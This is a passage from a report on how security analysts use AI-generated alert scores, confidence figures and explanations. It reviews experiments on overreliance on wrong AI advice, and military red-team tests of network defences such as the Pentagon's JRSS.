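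Confidence scores don't always help with ranking either. On a task of guessing which answer a teenager had written, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that for five of six leading models, stated confidence carried no useful information about whether the model was right. Small models may be even worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models of 3 to 9 billion parameters reported nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were correct. This matters for defence because small models are easier to run on an isolated classified network. None of these tasks is alert triage, so a centre would need to test its own model on its own past alerts.

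Some experimental triage systems already use a model's stated confidence to close alerts. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a "benign" verdict closes the alert if that confidence is at least 0.7, or 0.9 in another configuration. Even if the confidence scores were perfectly calibrated, a 0.7 cutoff would allow the system to close an alert with a 30% chance of being an attack. If missing an attack is 100 times as bad as investigating a benign alert, the cutoff would have to be about 0.99.

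*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a more careful design, in which one model argues for a classification, another challenges it and a third decides. The instructions reserve confidence of 0.8 or above for verdicts that the evidence directly supports, and warn that a "false positive" verdict may close the alert without further human review. This ties the score to a written standard that analysts can read, but it doesn't ensure that 80% of verdicts scored 0.8 are right.

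### Numbers, bands, words and "not sure"

No published experiment has compared all four formats among security analysts. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) set out to compare percentages, labels and sentences for chatbot users because earlier work had not settled how they compare. A SOC therefore has to choose a format based on indirect evidence and on what each one lets an analyst do.

An analyst needs a numerical confidence score to apply an escalation threshold that varies by asset, because a label such as "low" can cover probabilities on both sides of the threshold. But a number looks precise even if nobody has checked it. If a centre has no outcomes to calibrate the score against, showing the alert's position in the queue would be more honest.

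Bands are easier to act on, and students in the alarm experiments clearly used them, but people may treat the lowest band as if it meant "safe". A centre that uses bands could name each one after the action analysts should take, such as "check the logs before closing", and publish how often alerts in each band have been real.

Words are the least promising format for conveying confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reviews work in which hedged wording made people less likely to accept an AI's answers but no more accurate, because they became equally wary of right and wrong ones. Marking the doubtful parts of a text can also backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), highlighting individual uncertain words or fragments made people agree with the AI more without making them better at finding its errors. Marking uncertain relations between statements led people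 to check fewer outside sources, apparently because they relied on the markings instead. In a SOC, that would mean fewer searches of the raw logs.

The triage system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* lets the model answer "needs review" instead of "malicious" or "benign", so it doesn't have to give a verdict on weak evidence. This is useful if the analyst can then get information that the model lacked. However, a model that answers "needs review" to everything returns the whole queue to the analysts, and an overconfident model will rarely use the option on the alerts it gets wrong. A centre can check for both faults by recording how often the model abstains and having analysts investigate a random sample of the alerts it closed.

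## Experiments on explanations and AI-written advice

Unlike a confidence score, an explanation can help an analyst decide where to look. For example, it could point her to the unfamiliar workstation behind the supply sergeant's alert, which would prompt the phone call that resolves it. But an explanation can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. Experiments can separate these two effects only if the AI is sometimes wrong, and few experiments on security tools include deliberate errors.

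### Four ways to explain one alert

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. A common method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Suppose the model that scored the sergeant's login had only two inputs, the hour and the workstation. An ordinary login scores 10. An unusual hour alone would raise the score to 30, an unfamiliar workstation alone would raise it to 40, and the two together raise it to 87. SHAP averages what each input adds over every order in which they could be added:

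hour = ((30 − 10) + (87 − 40)) ÷ 2 = 33.5

workstation = ((40 − 10) + (87 − 30)) ÷ 2 = 43.5

These contributions and the starting 10 add up to 87. With 47 inputs there would be more than 140 trillion combinations to score, so software estimates the values or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the record and has the model score each one. It then fits a weighted sum to those scores, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original, and presents the weights as the explanation. LIME and SHAP can highlight different parts of the same record. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both methods with a log line about a failed login by a non-existent user called "admin". LIME highlights "Failed password", "invalid user" and "admin", while SHAP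 gives high values to "invalid user", "admin" and the source address. An analyst who saw only the LIME explanation might not think to look up the address.

Both methods explain the model's score rather than the login itself. If the score is wrong, an accurate attribution shows which inputs produced it, but the chart doesn't indicate that the score is wrong.

A counterfactual describes a change that would have produced a different result. If the system raises alerts at a score of 70, the sergeant's alert could carry the note "This would not have been flagged if the login had come from the usual workstation." A login at the usual hour would not have been flagged either, because neither input alone takes the score past 40. The SHAP values do not show this, because they split the joint effect of the two inputs between them.

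A written rationale gives the reasons in sentences, such as "The account logged in from an unfamiliar workstation at an unusual hour and then downloaded 40 MB, which is consistent with credential theft." It is quick to read, but a language model can write an equally fluent rationale for the opposite verdict, and its text may not reflect how another model calculated the score.

Added context is information from outside the alert, such as a record that the sergeant is on an exercise at another base until Friday. Only this form adds evidence the model did not have.

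### A comparison of explanation styles

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, published in January 2026, Mona Rajhans compared four displays in a mock SOC dashboard. The 24 participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in security. Each person triaged 16 alerts, four with each display, and labelled each alert as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive. Every alert came with an AI recommendation.

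| Measure | Confidence only | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Confidence plus rationale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 seconds | 16.7 seconds | 21.2 seconds | 19.1 seconds |
| Workload, out of 100 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Decisions changed after reading the explanation | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |
| "Trust calibration", out of 100 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

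The combined display showed a confidence bar and let people open a rationale underneath it. The counterfactual display let them move sliders to see how the recommendation would change. Accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between these two displays, but participants found the counterfactuals more demanding. Counterfactuals took 4.5 seconds longer per alert than rationales, which would add about 77 minutes of analysts' time a day on a queue of 1,020 daily alerts.

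These results are weaker than the percentages make them look. Participants made 96 judgements with each display, so the 17-point gap between the best and worst displays is a difference of about 16 or 17 judgements, less than one alert per person. No one worked without an explanation, so the study can't show whether any of the displays was better than none. Even the "confidence only" display let people hover over it to see how the confidence would change if the data changed, which is a limited kind of counterfactual.

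Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were wrong. If they were nearly always right, a display could raise accuracy just by persuading people to agree with them. The "trust calibration" score doesn't rule this out, because it comes from a questionnaire that measured how much people trusted the system, not whether that trust was well placed. The paper also calls any decision that people changed after reading the explanation "justified".

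Rajhans, who works for the security software vendor Palo Alto Networks, acknowledges that a sample this small supports only preliminary recommendations. One of these conflicts with the findings, because Rajhans proposes written rationales as the main form of explanation for junior analysts but also warns that novices trusted them too readily.

### Showing people less

An explanation can also help by reducing how much the analyst has to read. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that chooses which groups of network data to show for each alert, such as packet counts or payload information. They trained it to imitate simulated analysts because they had no records of real ones. The assistant shows SHAP evidence for and against each type of attack but doesn't recommend a verdict.

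Thirteen people tested it, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. They classified four alerts under each of three conditions, all of which included explanations and typical values for comparison.

| What participants could see | Correct | Correct on the false-positive alert | Average time per alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the data | 65.4% | 0 of 13 people | 187 seconds |
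| Only the data the assistant chose | 86.5% | 7 of 13 people | 142 seconds |
| The assistant's choice, with an option to see the rest | 65.4% | 0 of 13 people | 183 seconds |

Participants gave 11 more correct answers out of 52 when they saw only the chosen data than when they saw everything. Seven of the 11 came from the false-positive alerts. Each set of four alerts included one false positive, which the researchers had picked because it was hard for a model to classify, so a different choice could have changed the result a great deal.

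Participants always did the third condition last, so fatigue may explain part of its poor result. They also told Singh and colleagues that the two views sometimes seemed to disagree on the hard alerts, and that people without expertise didn't know which to believe. An experienced analyst might use the extra data better. She would also need access to it, because an assistant trained on past investigations could leave out the data that reveals a new kind of attack.

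Participants made far fewer mistakes with the chosen data than with all of it, but rated their trust in the explanations slightly lower (4.95 against 5.23), so a designer who relied on trust ratings would have picked the display that led to more mistakes.

Analysts at work may not open explanations. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, added SHAP charts to the tools of an 11-person security team. Red bars showed features that pointed towards malware, and green bars showed those that pointed away from it. Of the 2,834 alerts in the study, analysts promoted 17 for deeper investigation. They opened an explanation for two of the nine promoted before the new charts were added and two of the eight promoted afterwards, and the charts did not visibly improve their decisions.

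Those numbers are too small to measure an effect on accuracy. Analysts neglected the charts partly because the charts were in a separate program and some analysts had missed the training. More importantly, their job was to decide whether a file was malicious, not to check why one of several detectors had flagged it, and examining the file itself was often quicker. The people who maintained the model were more interested in the charts, but they also wanted a confidence figure, which the charts lacked.

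### Microsoft's trials of Security Copilot

The largest security experiments tested whole AI assistants rather than styles of explanation. Microsoft's Security Copilot summarises incidents, explains suspicious scripts, drafts reports and suggests responses. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) had people from outside Microsoft do these four tasks in a test environment and gave half of them access to the assistant.

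Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate* reports that newcomers to the profession gave 44% more accurate answers with Copilot and worked 26% faster. Their reports were 11% more accurate and their choices of response 73% more accurate. In another trial, with 147 experienced professionals, Microsoft reported a 49% higher "content score" for incident summaries.

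Because participants were randomly assigned, Copilot probably caused these gains, at least on the tasks tested. But relative gains don't show how many errors remained. A 44% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to 72% correct, or from 20% to about 29%. The tasks also came after triage, so the results don't show whether Copilot helps an analyst decide which alerts to close.

Microsoft has an interest in the outcome. In a promotional document, *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot*, it describes the results for professionals as "astounding". In a product announcement, Microsoft (2026) says "independent" trials found 77% more accurate verdicts from its phishing agent. That figure matches the result of the trial by Bono, who works for Microsoft.

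The 77% improvement also comes from a favourable case, a set of emails where the agent made no mistakes. It is an improvement in the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. When Bono assumed that the agent's precision and sensitivity were each 80%, the improvement fell to 48%. Under this assumption, analysts caught about 70% of attacks with the agent and 79% without it, although the difference was not statistically significant.

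A third group in Bono's trial saw the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but didn't know that an AI had sorted them. From this group's results, Bono estimated that 83% of the gain in attacks found per minute came from not having to review emails that the agent judged harmless, and only 17% came from seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons.

Other studies of AI assistants have similar limits. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* describes a test of a Dropzone AI product in which 148 people investigated two escalated alerts. The vendor's own page, *CSA Benchmark Study First Proof of AI's Real Impact in the SOC*, reports that people with the product were 45% to 61% faster and more accurate. Two scenarios are too few to show how often the product misleads people. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* asked 18 Google analysts which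 of two summaries of a real incident they preferred. Preferences can help in choosing a writing style, but people can prefer a well-written summary that reaches the wrong conclusion.

### When the advice is wrong

Better explanations should make people follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment outside security, tested this with an AI that was right 75% of the time.

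| Result | Plainest display | Richest display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct overall, calculated from the other two rows | 62% | 67% |

The richer display raised overall accuracy, but only because people agreed with the AI more often and the AI was usually right. They became no better at recognising its mistakes, and they would have been more accurate if they had always followed its advice. Rajhans's figures can't rule out the same pattern.

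Per 100 decisions, the richer display prevented about seven rejections of correct advice but caused about two more acceptances of wrong advice. It would do net harm if accepting wrong advice were more than about 3.4 times as bad as rejecting correct advice. In a SOC, this is likely when the wrong advice is to close an alert about a real attack.

In Bono's trial, the false "not malicious" verdicts that misled professional analysts came with plausible justifications. Bono took each one from a similar harmless email. For a fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, he used the justification given for a real one, after checking that it didn't obviously contradict the fake one. The verdict appeared on the main screen, but the justification was in a separate file that analysts didn't have to open, so the verdict alone may have caused much of the harm.

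Wording can also affect whether people follow advice. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave language-model assistants to people who weren't professional analysts. A group of 34 judged emails, and another 24 people judged network traffic. In the email task, a definite answer such as "This is a phishing email" multiplied the odds of people following the advice by about 4.8.

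The assistants' advice still helped more often than it hurt. Across both tasks, people corrected a mistake after right advice in 28 cases and abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice in eight. In another 14 cases, they ignored right advice and stayed wrong. People caught 59% of network attacks without the assistant and 75% with it. Tariq and colleagues attribute this gain to the assistant's instructions to treat events as suspicious, but on its own the assistant missed half of the attacks and raised no false alarms. Practice may explain part of the gain, because everyone in that group worked without the assistant first.

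According to the review of earlier work in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase overreliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Similarly, in an experiment with 2,784 people described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistaken suggestion when doing so took extra work.

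An explanation for a security alert should therefore make its claims easy to check. An analyst can find an error in seconds if the explanation is "First login from this workstation in 90 days" with a link to the login records, but she has nothing to test if it is only "Consistent with credential theft". A counterfactual about the workstation can also help her decide what to ask when she phones the sergeant's base.

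Questions and reasons to doubt the verdict may help more than further explanation supporting it. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions from the AI and displays of its confidence helped people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, while text explanations made no significant difference. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which reasons why the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance. For the sergeant's login, such a reason might be "This model has no information about travel or exercises." Neither paper tested security analysts.

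### Novices and experts

Expertise seems to give only limited protection from wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged tutoring decisions with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. When they saw only the AI's label, the tutors' overreliance rate was 66% and the public's was 76%. When the AI also gave written reasons, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Written reasons increased overreliance, while highlighting the relevant text had little effect.

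Experience with AI is different from expertise in the task, and its effect depends on the form of explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first choice. When the AI was wrong, text explanations led 73% of people without AI experience to switch, compared with 37% of people with it. But bar charts misled the experienced group most often, at 59%. An analyst who is used to AI could be wary of fluent text and still trust a SHAP chart too much.

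People may also be more careful in their real jobs than in paid online tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weak or no evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks that matched their work. Bono's trial is a reason not to rely on that pattern, since its participants were professional analysts doing a familiar task with a financial incentive to be accurate. Analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more attacks than others, perhaps because junior staff spend more time on reported emails. Recent practice at the task may therefore matter more than years in the profession.

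The best military evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. Cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries.

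In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9% for the public. For the roughly half of recommendations that were wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives switching rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

Military training is one possible reason for the difference. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, although the model adjusts for this. They also took the survey in 2025, whereas the public took it in 2022, before most people had used AI chatbots.

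Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this is probably a large overestimate. They counted correct advice as rejected whenever a person kept the same answer. Judging by the number of rounds, they seem to have included those in which the person's answer was already right and the AI agreed with it.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues treat this as well-placed trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they knew, but the researchers had varied the label and the correctness of the advice independently, so "tested" advice was no more likely to be right. An analyst may respond the same way to a tool with official approval, even if nobody has tested it on her network.

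### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

An analyst who sees "probable credential theft" before she opens the logs may look mainly for signs of theft. A system could instead show the evidence first, or ask for her own decision before revealing the verdict. Psychologists call these techniques cognitive forcing. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which deciding first reduced overreliance, but no published experiment with security analysts appears to have compared showing the verdict first with showing it later.

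Wrong AI advice can still mislead people who make their own decision before seeing it. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. All the pathologists judged first, so the study can't show whether seeing the AI's estimate first would have been worse.

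AI tools can also leave out the verdict altogether, as ContextBuddy does, partly to avoid overreliance. Its user study had no condition with a verdict, so it doesn't show that leaving it out helped. Analysts who do see a verdict may treat it separately from the evidence. At one SOC described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), analysts often kept an AI companion's evidence in their tickets but deleted its recommendation. On about a quarter of tickets they deleted its statement of uncertainty, which could make the case look more certain to the next reader.

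Asking analysts for a first decision takes time and may lead experienced analysts to dismiss good advice, a risk *ContextBuddy* notes with delayed recommendations. A centre could limit these drawbacks by asking for a first decision only for alerts on its most important servers and for a random sample of other alerts. It shouldn't ask only when the AI has judged an alert harmless, because analysts would soon work out what the request meant.

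A centre could also test the order on its own staff by taking past alerts with known outcomes, giving some of them wrong verdicts with plausible rationales, and randomly varying whether analysts see the verdict before or after making a decision. The main measure should be how often analysts catch an attack that the AI has labelled harmless. The centre should also record how often they reject correct verdicts, because a display that made analysts distrust every verdict would score well on the first measure alone.

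## Military exercises and operational tests

Armed forces attack their own networks to test how well their people and equipment defend them. The attackers, called a red team, imitate a foreign military or intelligence service, and the defenders are often the people who defend the network every day. The red team knows what it did and when, so evaluators can work out which attacks the defenders missed, which a SOC can seldom do in normal operations.

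In military exercises and operational tests, evaluators can rarely repeat an attack with a different alert display, and governments classify most of the detailed results. Published accounts also seldom specify whether a fixed rule or a learned model raised an alert, so they are evidence about how military defenders handle alerts in general, and only indirectly about AI-generated ones.

### An administrator compared with an IDS alone

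In *Intrusion detection and the role of the system administrator*, Sommestad and Hunstad (2013) of the Swedish Defence Research Agency arranged live attacks on five computer networks over four days. They compared the raw alarms from an intrusion detection system with the output of a system administrator using it, and studied the administrator's reasoning through interviews.

A significantly larger share of the administrator's alarms than of the IDS's corresponded to attacks, and the probability of detecting an attack did not fall significantly. As an invented example, suppose an IDS raises 1,000 alarms, 50 of them caused by attacks, and an administrator passes on 150, including 47 of the 50. The share of real alarms rises from 5% to 31%, and whoever acts on the alarms has 850 fewer to read, but three real alarms are not passed on.

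Finding no significant fall in detection doesn't rule out a small one, and four days may be too short to reveal it. Someone who only filters an IDS's alarms can't find attacks the IDS missed, so detection can only stay level or get worse. The students in the Wilmington experiment also raised the share of alerts that were real, but they missed some attacks.

Earlier interview studies had suggested that an IDS needs a competent administrator to be effective. Sommestad and Hunstad tested this by comparing an IDS with an administrator to one without, so their result can't be used to separate the benefit of competence from the benefit of having any administrator. Measuring the effect of competence would require a second, less experienced administrator working on the same alarms.

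The experiment also suggests that a defence centre should judge an AI filter by whether it misses fewer attacks than the centre's own analysts do when they cut the alert queue by the same amount. A vendor can easily show that its model removes false alarms from raw IDS output, but that is a weaker standard, because a competent person could already do the same in 2013.

### Correct detections that operators never used

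Tests of American weapons show what can happen when nobody filters the alarms. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed security tests run between 2012 and 2017 on weapon systems under development. The people in these tests were mostly weapon operators, not SOC analysts, and like the submarine technician in the theory section, they had other work to do during an attack.

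GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) includes several tests in which evidence of the attack was available but didn't help the operators.

| Evidence of the attack | Why it didn't help | What might have helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The IDS correctly flagged the test team's activity | Users did not know about the detection | Sending the alert to someone on watch |
| The IDS correctly flagged the activity, but it was always "red" | Warnings were so common that operators had become desensitised to them | Correcting the detector or display so that red is unusual |
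| System logs recorded the activity | Operators did not review the logs, and one system had no written procedure for doing so | Assigning the job and writing the procedure |
| The system went down when the test team rebooted it | Operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal | Repairing the cause of the ordinary crashes |

The "always red" case comes closer than any other published defence test to demonstrating alert fatigue, but inattention may not have been the problem. If the indicator was red whether or not an attack was under way, it gave operators no information about attacks. They would have been right to ignore it, and training them to be more alert would not have helped.

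Alternatively, the individual warnings behind the red status may have differed. An operator who opened them might then have found the test team, but she would have learned from the constant red not to look. If the warnings didn't differ, the system needs a better detector, but if they did, it might need only a display that separates new warnings from old ones. GAO didn't publish the number of warnings or name the weapon, so outsiders can't tell which problem the testers found.

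The crashes had a similar effect to false alarms. If a system crashes every week, an unexplained reboot is only weak evidence of an attack or a serious fault, though it would be strong evidence on a system that never crashes. An operator who reported every crash as an attack would soon lose her colleagues' trust. Fixing ordinary software faults can therefore make attacks easier to recognise, even if nobody changes the security tools.

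Alert fatigue can't explain most of the other failures. In some tests nobody detected the test team, including one in which it worked for several weeks and another in which it was deliberately "noisy". In others, users never learned of a correct detection, so they had no alert to grow tired of.

Awareness didn't guarantee an effective response either. In one test, operators noticed the intrusion attempts and tried to block them, but the test team easily got round the blocks. When operators missed an attack, the testers told them about it to assess their response, and some still couldn't respond effectively. Better alerts would not have been enough in those cases.

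Some officials responsible for the weapons dismissed the results as unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than a real attacker would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that real attackers don't have the testers' limits on time and money. Most assessments lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The teams also used fairly simple techniques. The reply is a persuasive argument that a determined attacker could get in, and a patient one would probably also be harder to notice.

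A stronger reason for caution is that GAO chose individual cases to illustrate its findings. It did not publish the proportion of tests in which operators noticed an attack, or in which they ignored a correct alert. The cases show that these failures happened to real military systems, but not how common the failures were. Some of the weapons may also have improved before they entered service.

### The Joint Regional Security Stacks

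The Pentagon's network defenders had better equipment but still did badly. Its Joint Regional Security Stacks (JRSS) were room-sized sets of hardware and software for blocking traffic, detecting intrusions and analysing network data. Each stack was meant to protect a group of bases and replace the mixture of tools that individual bases had bought. The 2017 list of JRSS manufacturers has 35 names, including Cisco, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks.

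The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent test office, followed the programme for years and summarised the results in its annual reports.

| Date | What evaluators examined | Result | What the Pentagon did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2017 | The Air Force's use of JRSS on the unclassified network | JRSS could not help defenders protect the network against realistic attacks | Continued to install stacks |
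| July–August 2019 | Use by the Air Force, Army and Navy | JRSS still performed poorly, on preliminary results | Continued to move users onto JRSS, with 13 of 20 planned stacks running |
| February 2020 | Four stacks on the secret network, before they carried any live traffic | Poor security | Shut down the secret-network stacks and postponed the rest |
| 2021 | No operational test of effectiveness | No new result | Cancelled the secret-network version and decided to retire the other within five years |

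DOT&E's report on the 2017 test, *Joint Regional Security Stack (JRSS)*, described the commercial technologies as mature. It attributed the failure to the difficulty of integrating them and to training and procedures that were not yet ready. Training had fallen behind installation, so operators were not prepared to configure such complex equipment. The armed services, DISA and US Cyber Command had also not agreed on shared tactics and procedures for defending the network.

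The teams were also short-staffed. Air Force operators said that a DISA team with enough people for four stacks was managing nine, and that the Air Force had half the staff it needed. The DISA team therefore had about 44% of the staff its workload required. If the hypothetical centre in the theory section were staffed at that level, its 120 hours of daily working time would fall to about 53. At ten minutes per alert, its analysts could investigate only 320 of its 1,020 alerts, leaving 700 uninvestigated however good the tools were.

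Overload may also have contributed, since the stacks processed very large flows of data, but DOT&E did not list data volume among the reasons for the 2017 failure and published no alert counts. It's unclear whether defenders had too many alerts, too few useful ones, or none at all for some attacks. If untrained operators configure a detector badly, it may never raise the alert. The published results don't distinguish that failure from one in which a defender saw the right alert and closed it.

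Attempts to fix the human problems had limited success. In 2018 a Pentagon committee ordered a review and follow-up work on training, performance and operating processes. This work ended in early 2019, but DOT&E's *JRSS* report for that year found that operator proficiency was still a shortfall. Users did not fully understand some of the tools, and new users wanted better training in how to configure them for their own missions. In the summer test, evaluators re-examined 17 known problems, closed eight, left nine open and found five new ones.

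The testing arrangements contributed to the slow progress. Assessments every six months left too little time to report the findings, correct the problems and revise the next test. Some scenarios also didn't match how the services used the equipment, so a poor result might partly reflect a poor scenario, though several years of similar results are hard to explain that way. DOT&E wrote in its *JRSS* report for 2020 that assessments since 2016 had continually shown the stacks unable to help defenders against realistic attacks. Suitable procedures and training for defensive operations still didn't exist.

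The February 2020 test is weaker evidence about analysts. The stacks on the secret network had no users behind them, so the red team tested the security of the equipment itself. A detector can give excellent alerts and be easy to break into, or the reverse. The result was a good reason to shut those stacks down, but it doesn't help explain why defenders on the unclassified network failed.

The training was missing partly because the Pentagon treated JRSS as a routine replacement of old technology rather than a formal acquisition programme, and so did not fund the people and training that such programmes normally get. It also did not make further installation depend on test results, although DOT&E had repeatedly recommended a pause.

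In the 2021 defence budget law, Congress required the Pentagon to either make JRSS a formal programme or end it. DOT&E's *Joint Regional Security Stack (JRSS)* report for 2021 records the decision to end it in favour of "Zero Trust", an approach that assumes intruders are already inside the network and controls access to each piece of data. The Pentagon later planned to switch off the last stacks by the end of September 2027, according to DOT&E's *Digital Modernization Strategy (DMS)* report for fiscal year 2024.

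Changing the design doesn't remove the need for skilled people. DOT&E's 2023 report *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* warned that full Zero Trust might require more training, expertise and automation than the Pentagon was planning. Zero Trust could limit the damage from a missed alert by making it harder for an intruder to reach other data. But someone still has to recognise when an intruder is using a stolen account within its legitimate permissions, as in the supply sergeant's case.

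### What training and reporting changed

DOT&E also sends red teams into military exercises, where it can compare many commands. It conducted 49 assessments in 2022. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* report for that year calls trained and capable defenders "the most critical attribute" for surviving cyberattacks. According to the report, better visibility of network activity had helped defenders succeed, but the value of the Pentagon's efforts to improve logging and analytics was "still unclear".

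The next year, DOT&E assessed nine of the military's joint commands and four services. Defences at the edge of the network were effective at most of them, and several had become faster at detecting and responding to threats. However, red teams that got inside were generally successful. DOT&E found that local defenders with better training and resources tended to be more capable.

That comparison is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training because the better-trained teams also had more resources, which could mean more analysts per alert or better sensors. Commands almost always did better when evaluators returned, probably because they had followed the advice from the previous assessment. They may also have learned to recognise the red team's habits, which would help less against an unfamiliar attacker.

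Recent tests at sea suggest that incident reporting can improve when crews have help close by. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes exercises in which red teams attacked Navy ships that were preparing to deploy and had a Navy cyber defence team embedded with them. The ships reported more incidents during these attacks than before. DOT&E credits the embedded team and the planned responses that it circulated before each assessment.

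This is encouraging, although a rise in reports can have several causes. Crews might have become better at recognising attacks, or they might have required less evidence before reporting one. They might also have noticed as many attacks before but not known whom to tell. Receiving a list of planned responses shortly before an assessment could have made them expect an attack. DOT&E did not publish the number of false reports, so the results don't show whether the crews' judgement improved.

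Across more than 70 assessment events in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, DOT&E also found gaps in how organisations reported detected incidents, coordinated with each other and responded. On ships, the problems included how crews reported and classified incidents. Intelligence about attacks did not always pass between services in the same region, and the reporting channels for highly classified networks had faults. An analyst who promptly escalates the right alert can still achieve little if the next organisation doesn't receive it.

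Red teams found it harder to get into networks and stay there. During Global Thunder 2025, an exercise involving US nuclear forces, evaluators observed measurable improvements in how defenders combined data from sensors on several nuclear command networks and used it in decisions. The measurements are not public. The improvement could have come from better software, better teamwork or practice, and another command would need to know which in order to decide how to spend its money.

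### Exercises are easier than war and harder than a normal shift

The attackers in most exercises are weaker than those defenders may face in a war. In 2022, DOT&E reported that commands seldom allowed realistic disruption and put their training objectives ahead of imitating the threat accurately. It had little data on whether forces could keep operating under an advanced attack. Some commands have since accepted more realism, but in 2025 they were still cautious about anything that might disrupt the training.

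These limits matter for alert decisions because they remove some of the harm from mistakes. If exercise rules prevent the red team from stopping fuel deliveries, nobody experiences the full consequences of missing the attack. Reacting to a false alarm also has no consequences if the rules prevent defenders from disconnecting the logistics server. Such an exercise can measure whether an analyst recognises an attack, but it's a poor guide to whether she would act on the alert when both mistakes would cause harm.

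Participants also know they are in an exercise and expect attacks, so they are probably more likely to report one than they would be on normal night shifts, when months may pass without an attack. Senior staff may be paying closer attention, and the best analysts may be on duty.

Long red-team operations are closer to defenders' normal work than two-week exercises are, because the red team stays on a network for months and moves quietly. Before the 2019 JRSS assessment, a red team spent four months establishing itself on networks behind the stacks, although DOT&E noted that this was more limited than a full persistent operation. DOT&E supported six long-running campaigns in fiscal year 2025. Such operations could show whether defenders neglect alerts after months of false alarms.

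Military exercises and operational tests require skilled attackers, who are scarce. In early 2019, evaluators had to reduce an assessment of JRSS to a rehearsal because the planned red team was unavailable. In 2023, DOT&E reported that red teams had lost many of their most experienced members and that replacing them would take years. The shortage limits the number of tests and makes it harder to tell whether defenders have improved or the red team has got worse.

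### AI-generated alerts in recent tests

The Pentagon's published work on AI in these assessments has mostly been about how to test the technology. In October 2024, DOT&E's assessment staff took part in a Navy event that paired AI-enabled attack tools with AI-enabled defences. They also held three working groups on methods and tools for testing AI and imitating attacks on it. DOT&E's list of activities for fiscal year 2025 totals 72 events, one of them labelled as AI and machine learning. DOT&E published no measure of how well people detected attacks when an AI had scored, summarised or closed some of their alerts.

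Testing of US Cyber Command's wider set of shared tools is also behind. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E had too little data for even a preliminary assessment of whether the combined system was effective. Good results for one AI tool would not show how analysts perform when they use it alongside several others.

DOT&E wants evaluators to pay more attention to operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to measure them. Surveys are less suitable for measuring alert decisions because perceived workload is a poor guide to performance, as it was in the vigilance experiment. In an exercise, evaluators can record behaviour directly by matching the red team's log with the times when the detector raised an alert, an analyst opened it, and someone reported or acted on it. For an AI tool, the most important figure would be the number of attacks for which the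 AI marked the alert harmless and an analyst then closed it.

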